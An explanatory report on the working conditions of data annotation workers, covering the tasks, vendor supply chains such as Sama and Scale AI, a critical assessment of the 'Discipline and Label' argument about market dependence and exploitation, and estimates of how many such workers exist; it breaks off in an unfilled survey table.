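# Working conditions and structural inequality among the world's data annotation workers

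## What data annotation is and how the work is bought

Data annotation is the human work of labelling, transcribing, ranking and checking the data that developers use to train and evaluate AI systems. A program learns to recognise cats from photographs in which people have marked the cats, and a chatbot learns which answers people like from many comparisons that people have made. Companies and researchers call these workers annotators, labellers, raters, crowdworkers or microworkers. Few are on the payroll of the company that builds the AI. Most work through online platforms or for outsourcing firms, very often in Kenya, India, the Philippines or Venezuela. Nobody has a good count of them, partly because the firms do not disclose their numbers.

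Much of the research on annotators examines whether people from different cultures label the same material differently. In *Discipline and Label*, Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) focus instead on power. They describe the relationship between annotators and the firms that buy their work as domination and exploitation, even if it looks voluntary, and argue that buyers pass their categories on to annotators through task instructions. How far these claims hold depends a good deal on what the work involves and who buys it from whom.

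### The tasks

The basic task in image work is to draw a rectangle, or bounding box, around every object of a given kind. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which documents a set of labelled photographs, describes how this job was split among three workers. One draws a box around a single object, a second checks that the box is tight, and a third checks that every object has a box. The designers chose this split because drawing a box takes far longer than answering a multiple-choice question, so paying one person to check a box costs less than paying several people to draw it and comparing the results. They also planted images with known answers to catch careless checkers. In a test on ten kinds of object, 99.2% of the boxes were accurate.

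The designers instructed annotators to draw those boxes around visible parts only, so if a table hid a person's legs, the box would leave out the area where the legs must be. They chose this rule because annotators and researchers alike would disagree about the hidden part. Most annotation guidelines contain many decisions like this.

To transcribe speech, an annotator plays a short recording and types what the speaker says, usually adding tags for background noise or a change of speaker. Developers of voice technology then train models on the pairs of sound and text. Whoever writes the guidelines normally decides whether "gonna" becomes "going to" and what to do with a word from another language.

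Annotators who label toxic text read each passage and assign it to a category such as hate speech or sexual abuse. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of snippets to a Kenyan outsourcing firm to be labelled, according to a TIME investigation reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content*. Some snippets described murder, torture and the sexual abuse of children in graphic detail. The labels were used to train a tool to detect such text.

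Ranking is the task that chatbots made common. The annotator sees a user's question with two answers from the model and picks the better one, sometimes adding a grade or a written reason. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the standard version, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

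so equal scores mean a coin toss and a lead of two points means about 88%. Further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. Unless the guidelines ask for more, only the choice itself enters the calculation, and an annotator who hesitated for five minutes counts the same as one who was sure.

In a more demanding task, annotators write the standards for judging a chatbot's answers. For example, if a tenant asks what to do about a landlord who will not return a deposit, the annotator writes a model answer and a checklist that gives points for telling the tenant to write to the landlord, stating the legal deadline, and inventing no laws. An AI model can then use the checklist to grade thousands of chatbot answers. Requesters often want people with professional training for this work and pay far higher rates than for drawing boxes.

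### An order on its way down

A company building a self-driving car might want annotated street scenes. This company, the requester, orders the work and writes the instructions. *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) gives the best description of what happens next. It draws on observation of the work and 46 interviews with workers and managers, carried out in 2023 at three Sama offices in Kenya and Uganda. Sama is a vendor, a firm that sells annotation and recruits the people who do it.

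The requester decides what counts as a pedestrian and how accurate the labels must be. Every project at Sama had to aim for at least 95% accuracy, and clients building self-driving cars sometimes wanted 98 or 99%, with outlines correct to the pixel. The requester also has more power over price. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Margarida Silva of SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, explains that large clients have many vendors to choose from, while a vendor can depend heavily on one client. Silva counted at least 30 vendors supplying Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Amazon alone appeared to use 18. A single client can bring in between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. When Google dropped the vendor Appen in 2024, Appen lost about 30% of its revenue and cut at least 100 direct employees. TELUS, another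 vendor, lists consolidation among its clients as a business risk that could lead them to press for lower prices.

SOMO campaigns on these issues, and Silva's map probably misses some suppliers because it relies on public documents. The revenue shares are harder to dispute, but they establish only bargaining strength, because the contracts that set the price per image are confidential.

The vendor decides how much of the contract price to pay out in wages. It trains the annotators on the requester's instructions and is the first to check their work. At Sama, quality analysts checked the annotators' images, and supervisors checked the analysts' work. The analysts were often former annotators with a good accuracy record, and they earned slightly more than annotators. The requester then ran its own audits and could return a batch for the vendor to redo. A requester can also split an order among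 several vendors, rank them and reward the winner.

Sometimes the client adds a layer by running its own platform. Microsoft's employees post tasks on its internal platform, the Universal Human Relevance System, while vendors such as Appen and Clickworker supply the workers. An annotator may therefore hold an account with one company and do tasks that another company's employee wrote. Consultations in Africa for *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, found that under such arrangements workers could not tell who was responsible for their wages or complaints. The consultations also found that annotators drew polygons and boxes without learning what the dataset was for.

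Annotators are at the bottom of the chain and set none of the terms of their work. Smart and colleagues write that annotators seldom get a channel for questioning the labels they must apply. Sama was a partial exception because its quality team took ambiguous cases to the client. This let knowledge move up the chain, but the client still decided how to label those cases.

### Piecework at home, wages in a centre

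Annotators work under two main arrangements. On a platform, the annotator works from home as an independent contractor and is paid for each completed task. In an outsourcing centre, the annotator is an employee who works in an office under a supervisor and earns a wage. Business process outsourcing (BPO) firms own these centres and also run call centres and payroll departments for clients abroad. Muldoon and colleagues distinguish six types by also considering whether the organisation specialises in AI data and whether it is part of the AI company. For working conditions, however, the difference between contractor and employee matters most.

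| | Platform | Outsourcing centre |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the order | The requester names a price per task and pays the platform a commission | Requester and vendor agree a contract |
| Worker's pay | The price of the task, if the requester accepts the result | A wage that the vendor sets |
| Instructions | The requester writes them and the worker reads them on screen | The requester writes them and the vendor trains its staff to follow them |
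| Quality check | The requester compares answers and can refuse to pay | The vendor checks first, then the requester audits and can return the batch |

The table describes an open marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The distinction between its columns is less clear on Remotasks, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI, because Scale AI both takes the requester's order and pays the workers by the task.

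Platforms are cheap and quick to scale up, but they leave most of the supervision to the requester. Muldoon and colleagues found that workers on general platforms rarely had training for the particular data, and that a requester usually could not send poor work back for correction. Refusing payment was the main remedy. A centre costs more but gives the client trained staff, confidentiality agreements and a contact person. GIZ describes centres where software times each worker and flags idle minutes while supervisors walk the floor, so the contrast that Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) draw in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, between human management in centres and algorithmic management on platforms, is too simple.

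The evidence on whether employment in a centre is more secure is mixed. Muldoon and colleagues found that a large share of Sama's workers had been there for three to five years. GIZ reports contracts of under six months across several regions, and Kenyan firms that time contracts to expire just before workers qualify for regular benefits. These findings could both be true if firms keep renewing short contracts, since workers would then stay for years without much security. One clear advantage of centres for workers is that people in the same building can go on strike together.

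Platforms seem to be the more common arrangement. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), most data workers in poorer countries use global platforms as independent providers, and only some work for companies, call centres or startups. Pidoux and colleagues mapped 17 outsourcing firms operating across 43 African countries. In September 2025, Uber began a pilot that lets its drivers in 12 Indian cities label data through the company.

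### Where content moderation comes in

Muldoon and colleagues exclude social media moderators from their definition of AI data work unless the moderators' decisions feed into AI production. They do so because a moderator's decision immediately determines whether a post stays on a platform such as Facebook or TikTok, while an annotator's label goes into a dataset and affects the world only later, through a model.

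Platforms often keep moderators' decisions and train automatic detection systems on them, so Pidoux and colleagues count both moderators and annotators as data workers. Some of the researchers they cite treat moderation as a kind of near-real-time annotation. Others object that moderation is more than labelling, because moderators face unpredictable cases that the written rules don't cover.

Data annotation and content moderation also share employers. Sama annotated data for AI companies, and between 2019 and 2023 it also employed the Nairobi moderators who reviewed Facebook posts, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Former workers then sued both Sama and Meta in Kenya. Mophat Okinyi, who co-wrote the African mapping study, was a data labeller and quality analyst at Sama and now belongs to the African Content Moderators Union. So a lawsuit, union or questionnaire that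 starts at such a firm can easily include both annotators and moderators.

Evidence of harm in one kind of data work may not apply to another. Findings about psychological injury among Facebook moderators have very little bearing on people who draw boxes around parked cars. They are more relevant to annotators who label descriptions of child abuse for a chatbot's safety filter, because those annotators read much the same material as moderators.

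### How the market grew

Amazon built Mechanical Turk to help label data for its own store, then opened it to others in 2005. Requesters posted small jobs, typically for a few cents each, and anyone who qualified could take them. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, called it "artificial artificial intelligence". In 2008 Leila Janah founded Samasource, later Sama, as a non-profit to bring digital work to poor people in East Africa and elsewhere. It became a for-profit in 2019 and announced its liquidation in November 2026.

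The project that proved the value of this labour to AI researchers was ImageNet, an attempt to collect photographs for most English nouns. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, slides by two of its founders, reproduce the sum that made them look for help. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate images in each, about three people to verify every image and a speed of two images a second, the job comes to

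$$\frac{40{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 3}{2} = 600 \text{ million seconds},$$

or 19 years without sleep for one person. The team had started with students. It then turned to Mechanical Turk, where about 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled the collection between 2007 and 2010.

The categories came from WordNet, an existing database of English words, and workers judged whether a photograph showed a given category. For each category, the team first collected at least ten votes per image on a sample, then used the level of agreement to decide how many votes the remaining images needed. An image of a Burmese cat might need five votes, while images in easier categories needed far fewer. The team kept an image only if a convincing majority of votes supported it. Independent checks put the accuracy at 99.7%. The method also shows how a requester could treat disagreement among workers as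 error and leave it out of the data.

In 2012 a neural network won the contest built on ImageNet by a wide margin, and the current boom in deep learning followed. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, calls the Mechanical Turk workers the revolution's "unsung heroes". In their slides, Li and Deng thank about three dozen contributors by name and the workers as a group, "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers".

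Self-driving cars required more accurate annotation, which led requesters to use specialised vendors. Chatbots then created demand for workers who could judge language. Google used Appen's workers to train the model it now calls Gemini, and vendors' staff also test finished chatbots for false or dangerous answers. The sums involved grew as a result, and in June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI. Google, which reportedly accounted for about a fifth of Scale's income, soon said it would cut ties. A month later Scale announced that it would let go 200 employees and 500 subcontractors, though it told SOMO that Meta's investment was not linked to its contributors' earnings or opportunities.

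Mechanical Turk did not share in this growth. A worker and organiser on the platform told CNBC that workers had been leaving for Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific for years, and a 2023 study found that up to 46% of those who remained were using AI to do their tasks, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Amazon stopped taking new customers in July 2026 and closed the marketplace on September 30. Requesters had until October 30 to approve or reject the last completed tasks, after which any still pending would be approved automatically, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026).

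## The argument from market dependence and dispossession

When Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, its workers had no say in the decision and had to find another buyer for their work. Smart and colleagues attribute this kind of weakness to the wider market, in which annotators must sell their work to meet basic needs while companies can look for the lowest price anywhere in the world.

*Discipline and Label* is a theory paper with no new data. Smart and colleagues describe their contribution as placing existing findings about annotators in a theoretical framework. Much of the paper concerns psychology and the export of Western social categories, and the argument about labour takes up a few paragraphs near the beginning and the end. Six of the seven authors list Google Research as an affiliation, so this criticism of the industry comes largely from inside a company that buys annotation on a huge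 scale.

### What Smart and colleagues claim

Smart and colleagues argue that annotation spreads market dependence, the condition of having to sell one's labour on whatever terms are offered because there is no other way to meet basic needs. It spreads among people who have been dispossessed, meaning they have lost the land, savings, public provision or secure wage that let them live without accepting such terms. Platforms break a job into its smallest parts, offer these to people in many countries at once, and find the lowest price at which somebody will do them. Smart and colleagues conclude that annotation "produces and maintains" the need to take low-wage work.

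Showing that annotation produces market dependence takes different evidence from showing that it maintains it. Badly paid work can maintain dependence because someone whose earnings cover only this week's food has to work again next week. To produce it, annotation would have to leave people more dependent than before. That could happen if they gave up farming or study for it, or borrowed money for a laptop, and then the tasks ran out. Smart and colleagues describe no such case, and the source they cite here, Seb Franklin's *The Digitally Disposed* (2021), is a work of theory and intellectual history.

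Smart and colleagues then turn to the sale of labour, which economists and machine-learning researchers usually treat as a voluntary exchange for money. They base their charge of domination on the conditions under which people agree to the sale. Most of the argument depends on this step, but they give it only a few sentences. They do not define domination, and they cite other works, chiefly Søren Mau's book *Mute Compulsion*, for the reasoning.

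Finally, Smart and colleagues claim that research on annotation, their own field, has mostly been willing to acknowledge and even "revel in cultural difference" without seriously challenging structural inequality, a lasting difference in power and reward that comes from people's positions in institutions and markets. The word "mostly" is hard to reconcile with their own bibliography, which includes *Ghost Work*, Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's 2019 book on platform labour; a study of outsourcing between France and Madagascar; and a 2022 paper by Milagros Miceli, Julian Posada and Tianling Yang whose title asks why people talk about bias when they mean power. They also do not count how many studies challenge structural inequality and how many do not. The claim is more plausible if it covers only research on the diversity of annotators.

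They call for more research on structural inequality in annotation. They do not endorse automated annotation, which others had proposed both to save money and to avoid the problem of whose judgement the labels contain. They describe their argument as "social and political", not technical. They don't explain why automation would fail as a remedy, but a reason follows from their premises. If people annotate because they have no better way to make a living, automating the work takes away their income without giving them an alternative.

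### From stolen land to invisible threads

The oldest of these ideas is what Karl Marx called primitive accumulation, the process that first separated working people from the land and tools they had lived by. Marx thought this happened mostly through violence. *'The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations'* (Mau, 2021) quotes his list of methods, which includes conquest, enslavement, robbery and murder. But Marx also held that violence becomes much less necessary once the separation is complete. A feudal lord had to threaten peasants to get labour out of them because they had fields and could feed themselves. Workers without land or tools need wages to live, so an employer has power over them just by being able to refuse to hire them.

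Mau builds a theory of power on this difference. Violence works through fear of pain and death, and ideology by shaping what people believe to be fair or possible. Economic power works indirectly, by rearranging the material conditions in which people have to live so that their own needs push them towards the employer. Mau quotes Marx, who wrote that the Roman slave was held by chains and the wage labourer is held by "invisible threads", and that workers are "compelled to sell themselves voluntarily".

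Mau's version fills the gap that Smart and colleagues leave. An annotator can read and understand the terms, accept them without anyone threatening her, and still be subject to economic power, because refusing would leave her without money for food. Mau stresses that this domination is impersonal and that competition puts pressure on firms too. A vendor that raised wages on its own might lose the contract to one that did not.

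This argument takes the term market dependence from the historian Ellen Meiksins Wood. In *From Opportunity to Imperative*, Wood notes that dictionaries define a market by the opportunities it offers to buy and sell, and asks why people also talk of market *forces*, since force suggests coercion. Her answer is historical. According to Wood, in *The Agrarian Origins of Capitalism*, French peasants of the early modern period sold surplus crops at market but kept possession of most of the land, so they did not need the market to live. Many English tenants did need it, because landlords let farms at whatever rent the market would bear, and a tenant who could not produce cheaply enough to pay it lost the farm. Landowners also fought to extinguish customary rights, such as grazing animals on common land, gathering firewood and collecting what the harvest had left behind, which had given poorer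 villagers something to live on outside the market.

The English tenants Wood describes were not wage workers, which makes them a good comparison for people on annotation platforms. In *A Response to Critics*, Wood argues that producers became market dependent long before most of them sold their labour for a wage. A platform annotator is also formally independent, works at home with her own equipment and has to stay competitive to keep her access to tasks. Wood writes that tenants responded to this pressure by driving themselves and their families harder. An annotator who sits up all night waiting for tasks is doing something similar, although she can lose her account in a minute, whereas English tenants usually had a lease.

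In *The New Imperialism* (2003), the geographer David Harvey argued that the processes Marx placed at the birth of capitalism never stopped, and renamed them accumulation by dispossession. His modern examples include the privatisation of public services, the loss of pension rights and the destruction of savings through inflation. Harvey's much broader concept can cover the loss of a pension or the value of a salary, which is much closer to what annotators might have lost than the fields taken from Marx's peasants.

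Franklin extends the idea to information. *Race after information-value*, a review of *The Digitally Disposed* in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, explains that Franklin sees capitalism as a system that recognises only what it can compute and sorts people by race and gender in the process. One of the book's examples is the slave narrative of Olaudah Equiano, in which slave traders turn a person into an entry with a price. In this account, people who cannot connect to the network of exchange face disposal. Glasson (2023) writes in *Review of The Digitally Disposed* that participation in social relations mediated by value has become mandatory. Franklin's evidence consists of texts by inventors, mathematicians, novelists and artists. These can illustrate the idea of compulsory connection, but they cannot show whether a person labelling images in Nairobi had another way to earn a living.

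### Difference in place of inequality

Smart and colleagues cite the sociologist Ruha Benjamin to support their criticism of research on cultural difference. In *Race after Technology*, Benjamin (2019) writes that cosmetic diversity too easily replaces substantive change. Companies celebrate food, language and dress but do not address the disadvantages people face in employment, education and policing. One of her examples is Netflix, which can show Black viewers a poster featuring a film's Black supporting actors without casting more Black leads.

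Benjamin's earlier essay, *Conjuring difference, concealing inequality* (2014), gives a more precise account of how this happens. It reviews *Racecraft*, a book by Karen Fields and Barbara Fields about the habit of presenting racism as race. For example, people say that a police officer shot an unarmed teenager "because he was black", which makes the victim's colour the cause and leaves the officer and the institutions behind him out of the explanation. Benjamin endorses the Fieldses' warning that such talk can crowd inequality off the public agenda.

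In annotation, the worry is that researchers may improve a dataset without considering how unequally its annotators are paid. Suppose a research team finds that annotators in Lagos and Berlin disagree about whether a joke is offensive. The team recruits more people in both cities, records their nationalities and publishes every answer instead of a majority vote. This improves the dataset, but annotators in Lagos may still earn a fraction of what those in Berlin earn, and the team might never think to report the difference.

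The philosopher Nancy Fraser described the same displacement in politics in the 1990s. In *From Redistribution to Recognition*, she observed that demands for recognition of group identity were replacing demands for redistribution of wealth while material inequality was growing. None of this establishes that studying cultural difference causes anyone to neglect pay. A researcher could do both, and Miceli and Posada, among others, have written about labels and labour together. The claim is about where attention and research money go, and checking it would require counting papers and grants.

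### Injustice without a culprit

Smart and colleagues take their account of responsibility from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) writes that structural injustice exists when institutions together place large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving others power or abundance. It differs from an individual's crime or a deliberately repressive policy because most of the people involved are following accepted rules and pursuing ordinary goals.

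Young's main example is clothing, but her description would need few changes to fit annotation. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through a US importer, which passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which used several factories, some of which sent work out to people's homes. J.C. Penney dealt with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Young writes that wages were often less than 6% of the retail price. Small subcontractors near the bottom of the chain were often close to insolvency, and the firms above them usually had no legal responsibility for how the subcontractors treated workers.

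Under what Young calls the liability model, responsibility lies with whoever directly caused the harm, which here would be the factory owner. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to change it. One consequence, as the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, summarises it, is that assigning responsibility no longer means isolating perpetrators. Young also agrees with the philosopher Onora O'Neill that people who can do more have greater obligations. Smart and colleagues use this to argue that AI fairness researchers have obligations to annotators in other countries, including those they never hired.

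The model's weakness is that it can give everyone a duty without making anyone in particular responsible for carrying it out. Requesters, vendors, governments, researchers and chatbot users all contribute to the annotation market, but that does not settle who should pay for a higher wage.

### What an annotator can have lost

Dispossession implies that people once had something, as English villagers had the common land. Two invented but ordinary cases illustrate what annotators might have had.

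The Venezuelan is an accountant with a salary, some savings and an expected pension. Venezuela's central bank put inflation for 2018 at about 130,000%, so prices rose roughly 1,300-fold in a year. Salaries rose far more slowly, and the accountant's monthly pay eventually bought only a few days' food. She begins labelling images for a platform that pays in dollars. Her loss fits Harvey's concept closely, because inflation destroyed the secure wage and the savings that had let her turn down such work, though no annotation company took them. The usual explanation for the inflation is that the government printed money as its oil income collapsed, and economists dispute how much US sanctions added.

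The Kenyan graduated two years ago and has never had a secure job. He has applied for dozens, and lives with an uncle. When an outsourcing centre offers him a short contract, he takes it. He has not lost a salary, because he never earned one. Earlier generations suffered real losses, when British settlers seized farmland in the early twentieth century or when repeated division left family plots too small to feed another household. But plenty of his classmates with the same family history found good jobs.

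Mau's vocabulary suits the graduate better. In Spectre's interview *On the Economic Power of Capital*, Mau explains that "proletarian" basically means propertyless, so the word applies to anyone without independent means, whether or not he has ever had an employer. In the article, Mau adds that employers can count on a supply of labour only if a worker's relatives are also unable to support him for long. The uncle's spare room therefore gives the graduate a little bargaining power, because it lets him hold out for a few more months. Mau also lists the periodic growth of a surplus population, people for whom there is no steady work, among the sources of economic power. A graduate competing with thousands of others is easy to replace even if he is good at the job.

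Both the Venezuelan accountant and the Kenyan graduate depend on the market, but only the accountant was dispossessed in the direct sense. If salaries in Caracas recovered, she could go back to accounting, and platforms would lose her. The graduate has no earlier livelihood to return to, so whether he keeps supplying labour to platforms depends on whether the Kenyan economy creates enough professional jobs. Smart and colleagues miss this difference when they write of "dispossessed people" in general. Their argument would be stronger if it rested on market dependence and treated dispossession as one of several routes into it.

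### The deal leaves both sides better off

Even if all of this is right, an annotator in Nairobi still chose the job, presumably because the alternatives were worse, and the requester got its labels. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, in *Exploitation* (1996), called such cases mutually advantageous exploitation and examined how they could be worse than no transaction at all. A company in California does no wrong if it never hires anyone in Kenya, yet if it hires a Kenyan at a wage she prefers to her other options, she is better off than if it had not hired her.

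The philosopher Matt Zwolinski applied this to sweatshops in a 2007 article, *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*. He argued that a worker's choice deserves respect both as an exercise of her autonomy and as evidence of what she prefers. Campaigners who get the factory closed take away the option she had judged best. The argument applies equally to annotation centres. Payment records and experiments are needed to measure how much annotators gain from the work, but few people would keep doing it for months if they gained nothing.

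Young accepted part of this. She granted that sweatshop workers often live better than they did in the countryside, that wages properly vary with the local cost of living, and that raising some workers' wages might put others out of work. But she argued that where normal wages are too low to live on, the possible job losses are a reason to reject normal market conditions, not to give up on living wages.

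A small calculation shows why mutual benefit does not settle whether a deal is fair. Suppose an hour of annotation is worth $10 to the requester and the annotator's best alternative pays $1. Any wage between $1 and $10 benefits both of them. In the standard economic model of bargaining, the wage is

$$w = w_0 + \beta\,(v - w_0)$$

where *v* is what the hour is worth to the buyer, *w₀* is the worker's best alternative, and *β*, between 0 and 1, is her bargaining power. If *β* is 0.1, she earns $1.90. Her gain is 90 cents and the requester's is $8.10. The deal would also have been mutually beneficial at $9, so knowing that both sides gain tells us almost nothing about whether $1.90 is a fair price.

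Wertheimer did not think that it was automatically fair either. He considered a price exploitative if it departed from what a competitive market would produce, which gives the dispute something to measure. If many requesters competed for annotators who could easily move between them, the wage would rise towards $10. If buyers can hold it near $1.90 because few annotators leave when pay falls, which economists call monopsony power, then the annotator is exploited by Wertheimer's criterion as well as Mau's. Finding *v* is difficult because contract prices are secret and some of the $10 would in any case go on offices, checking and the vendor's profit.

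Defenders of the work are right that if annotation is the best option people have, taking it away harms them, whether through a boycott, a ban or replacement by a model, and this matters for policy. Smart and colleagues seem to agree, since their refusal to endorse automation makes most sense if losing the work is worse than keeping it. The terms of the work are still in dispute, and the fact that both sides benefit does not justify them.

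### Nearly everyone needs a wage

A software engineer in California also has to sell her labour to pay the rent, so she is market dependent by Wood's definition. So are the companies that employ her, because they must buy labour and sell products to survive. Mau goes further and writes that capitalism requires the proletarianisation of virtually everyone outside the ruling classes. If the condition is that general, it can at most explain why people work for wages, not why annotators in particular earn little and have so little say.

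Market dependence comes in degrees. An engineer may have savings for a year without work, unemployment insurance, a contract and several firms that would hire her. An accountant in Caracas may have savings for a week and only one annotation platform that accepts people from her country. Both must eventually sell their labour, but the engineer can refuse a bad offer and the accountant usually cannot. Measuring dependence therefore requires knowing how long a worker could go without income, how many other buyers there are for their labour and what their next best job pays.

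This rescues the argument, but market dependence no longer distinguishes annotators from other workers. The explanation must instead come from inequality between positions, which is Young's subject. Annotators also then resemble garment workers, call-centre staff and delivery drivers in the same cities. If they earn more than those workers and have safer jobs, as some may, they might still be exploited, but there would be little reason to single out the AI industry. And if annotators in rich countries face the same rules and arbitrary rejections, the cause would lie partly in how buyers organise the work and less in the workers' poverty.

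### The colonial comparison

Many critics of the industry go further and describe annotation as a continuation of colonialism. Smart and colleagues barely develop the comparison, though they draw on Franklin, who links the slave trade to modern computing. Posada, who interviewed annotators in Venezuela, called his book *Platform Extractivism*, after the word Latin American critics use for economies built on exporting raw materials. As under colonialism, poor countries supply cheap labour, companies in rich countries turn the results into valuable products, and most of the profit stays in the rich countries.

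It is less clear how much this argument explains. Colonial governments seized land and forced people to work, while annotation companies recruit willing workers. Venezuela became independent from Spain two centuries ago and was one of the richest countries in Latin America for much of the twentieth century, so its annotators' troubles have far more to do with recent inflation than with Spanish rule. Former colonies also differ widely from one another. Firms looking for cheap, educated workers with internet access who speak the client's language would choose much the same places whatever their views on empire.

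In *Eurocentric Anti-Eurocentrism*, Wood objects to treating capitalism and colonial conquest as the same thing. On her account, capitalism began with a change in English farming, which led to the pressure to compete and expand. If she is right, market dependence can spread to Nairobi through ordinary contracts, and an argument about annotation can rest on market dependence without taking colonialism as a premise. Her critics have replied that she gives imperialism too small a part, and the dispute is unresolved.

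Colonial history seems to explain where some annotation work is sent. French companies send it to Madagascar, where educated people speak French, and English-language work goes to Kenya, India and the Philippines. Colonial history may also explain why some countries had so few good jobs when the platforms arrived. These claims are more useful than the general analogy because they are specific enough for a historian to check.

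### Four tests

Smart and colleagues do not propose a way to test their argument. The four tests below are based on this report's interpretation of what the argument implies, and are designed so that evidence could count for or against it.

The entry test concerns why people take up the work. If market dependence drives them, they should start when other livelihoods fail, for instance after a currency collapse or a long search for work, and leave when they find something better. They should also spend their earnings on food and rent more often than on extras. Evidence that most annotators already have adequate jobs and label images for pocket money would count against the argument, because they would be using the market without needing it, as Wood's French peasants did.

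If the argument is right, annotators' pay should depend more on where they live than on what they produce. Suppose two annotators do equally good work worth $10 an hour and have the same weak bargaining power of 0.1. Under the bargaining equation, the one whose best alternative pays $1 earns $1.90, while the one whose best alternative pays $7 earns $7.30, almost four times as much. The prediction fails if pay rises mainly with skill, speed and accuracy, or if people in different countries earn the same for the same task. A pay gap between locations would not by itself show domination, because wages in competitive markets also vary with location, as Young conceded. The gap points to domination only if buyers can keep pay low without losing their workers.

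Control is therefore the most important of the four. If the relationship is one of domination, buyers would be able to set prices, deadlines and rules on their own, and annotators would be unable to bargain over them or leave without serious loss. Useful evidence includes what happens after an unfair rejection, whether annotators stay when pay falls, and whether those who organise keep their jobs. If annotators moved freely between buyers and got better terms by threatening to leave, that would be strong evidence against Smart and colleagues' argument, even if their pay were low.

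The labels test checks whether the requester's definitions override the annotator's own judgement where the two conflict. The argument predicts that they will, because people who cannot refuse the terms of a job are unlikely to be able to refuse its categories. Recruiting annotators from more cultures would then change the labels very little as long as the instructions stayed the same. It would count against the argument if cultural differences showed up in the labels despite strict instructions, or if annotators regularly got the categories changed. The test also needs a comparison group, because a well-paid radiologist who marks tumours for an AI company follows a protocol too, and few people would call that domination. The comparison should establish whether poorly paid annotators have less room to object than she does.

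## Surveys of who the workers are and what they earn

To apply the entry and pay tests, researchers need to know who annotators are, why they started and what they earn. Surveys can provide this information, ideally by questioning a random sample from a list of all annotators. No such list exists, however, and nobody knows how many annotators there are.

### How many annotators there are

The commonly cited figure of 150 to 430 million data workers comes from the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023), which estimated the number of online gig workers of every kind, including people who design logos, translate contracts or write software for clients they met through a website. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) attributed the figure to the World Bank but described these people as annotating images, text and audio. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du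 and Okolo, 2025) called them "data laborers", and the researcher Milagros Miceli calls them data workers in a film trailer that opens Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South* (2026). If 435 million people labeled data, they would make up one in eight of the world's workers.

The Bank's researchers used two methods. For the lower figure, they collected the numbers of registered workers that about 60% of platforms publish, and used a statistical model to predict the rest from web traffic. Workers in the Bank's surveys used 1.83 platforms on average, so the researchers divided the total by 1.83 to avoid counting people twice, which gave 154 million people. Many people open an account and never do a task. The researchers used web traffic to estimate that only about 52 million were active, though the chapter's conclusion gives 60 million. An earlier study by Otto Kässi and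 colleagues found 163 million registered accounts, of which only 14 million had ever been used for work.

The upper figure comes from a survey in the summer of 2022. People in 17 low- and middle-income countries who mistyped a web address or landed on an abandoned site saw a questionnaire instead of an error page. Of the 7,015 who completed it, 956 said that they had done short online tasks or jobs through a website or app in the past year. The researchers weighted the answers by age, gender and education and multiplied each country's share by its number of internet users. They then used web traffic to fill in the countries they had not surveyed. For example, they estimated 17.5 million online gig workers in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, which produce 80.6% of sub-Saharan Africa's visits to gig platforms, so the region's total came to

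$$\frac{17.5 \text{ million}}{0.806} \approx 21.7 \text{ million}.$$

The regional figures added up to 412.5 million. Adding 22 million for North America, a figure taken from an older study, brought the total to about 435 million.

This total includes anyone who did even one paid online job in the year. The researchers classed 106 million people as marginal, meaning that they spent under ten hours a week on gigs and earned less than a quarter of their income from them. The researchers also checked their method against a labour force survey from Vietnam. The two agreed fairly well on the number of people whose main work was online gigs, but the Bank's method gave more than four times as many gig workers overall as the survey.

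Only a small part of this work is annotation. According to the slides for the World Bank's *Working Without Borders*, platforms that specialise in microtasks, such as tagging images or answering surveys, attract about 10% of the traffic to gig platforms. Ten per cent of 52 million active workers would be about 5 million. That figure is very rough because traffic measures visits rather than workers, and another 39% of it goes to platforms that offer every kind of work, including some annotation. It also leaves out employees of outsourcing centres such as Sama's, who don't find work through platforms. The evidence supports little more precision than GIZ's estimate of "millions" of workers.

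The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who has surveyed data workers for years, told Democracy Now! that he was "a bit suspicious" of the Bank's estimates. He still suggested about 160 million for 2021, close to the figure he and his colleagues had given elsewhere for data workers and freelancers together. For France alone, his group estimated about 260,000 workers on data work platforms. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which the vendor Scale AI hosts on its website, puts the number of "earning opportunities" in the United States at 200,000 in 2024.

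### How the surveys found people

Casilli's research group, DiPLab, has done most of the surveying. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) compared data workers in Venezuela, Brazil, Madagascar and France, and the group later surveyed Egyptians for *Data Work in Egypt*. For *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) sent a short questionnaire to workers in Kenya. Their co-author Mophat Okinyi is the former Sama analyst who now organises data workers. Mushro (2025) wrote *From Double to Triple Burden*, about women annotators in Latin America, while affiliated with the annotation vendor Sapien AI. Fairwork (2025), a research project in Oxford and Berlin that scores platforms on how they treat workers, surveyed people on 16 platforms, several of which sell annotation.

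| Where | When | Questionnaires | How the researchers reached people |
|---|---|---|---|
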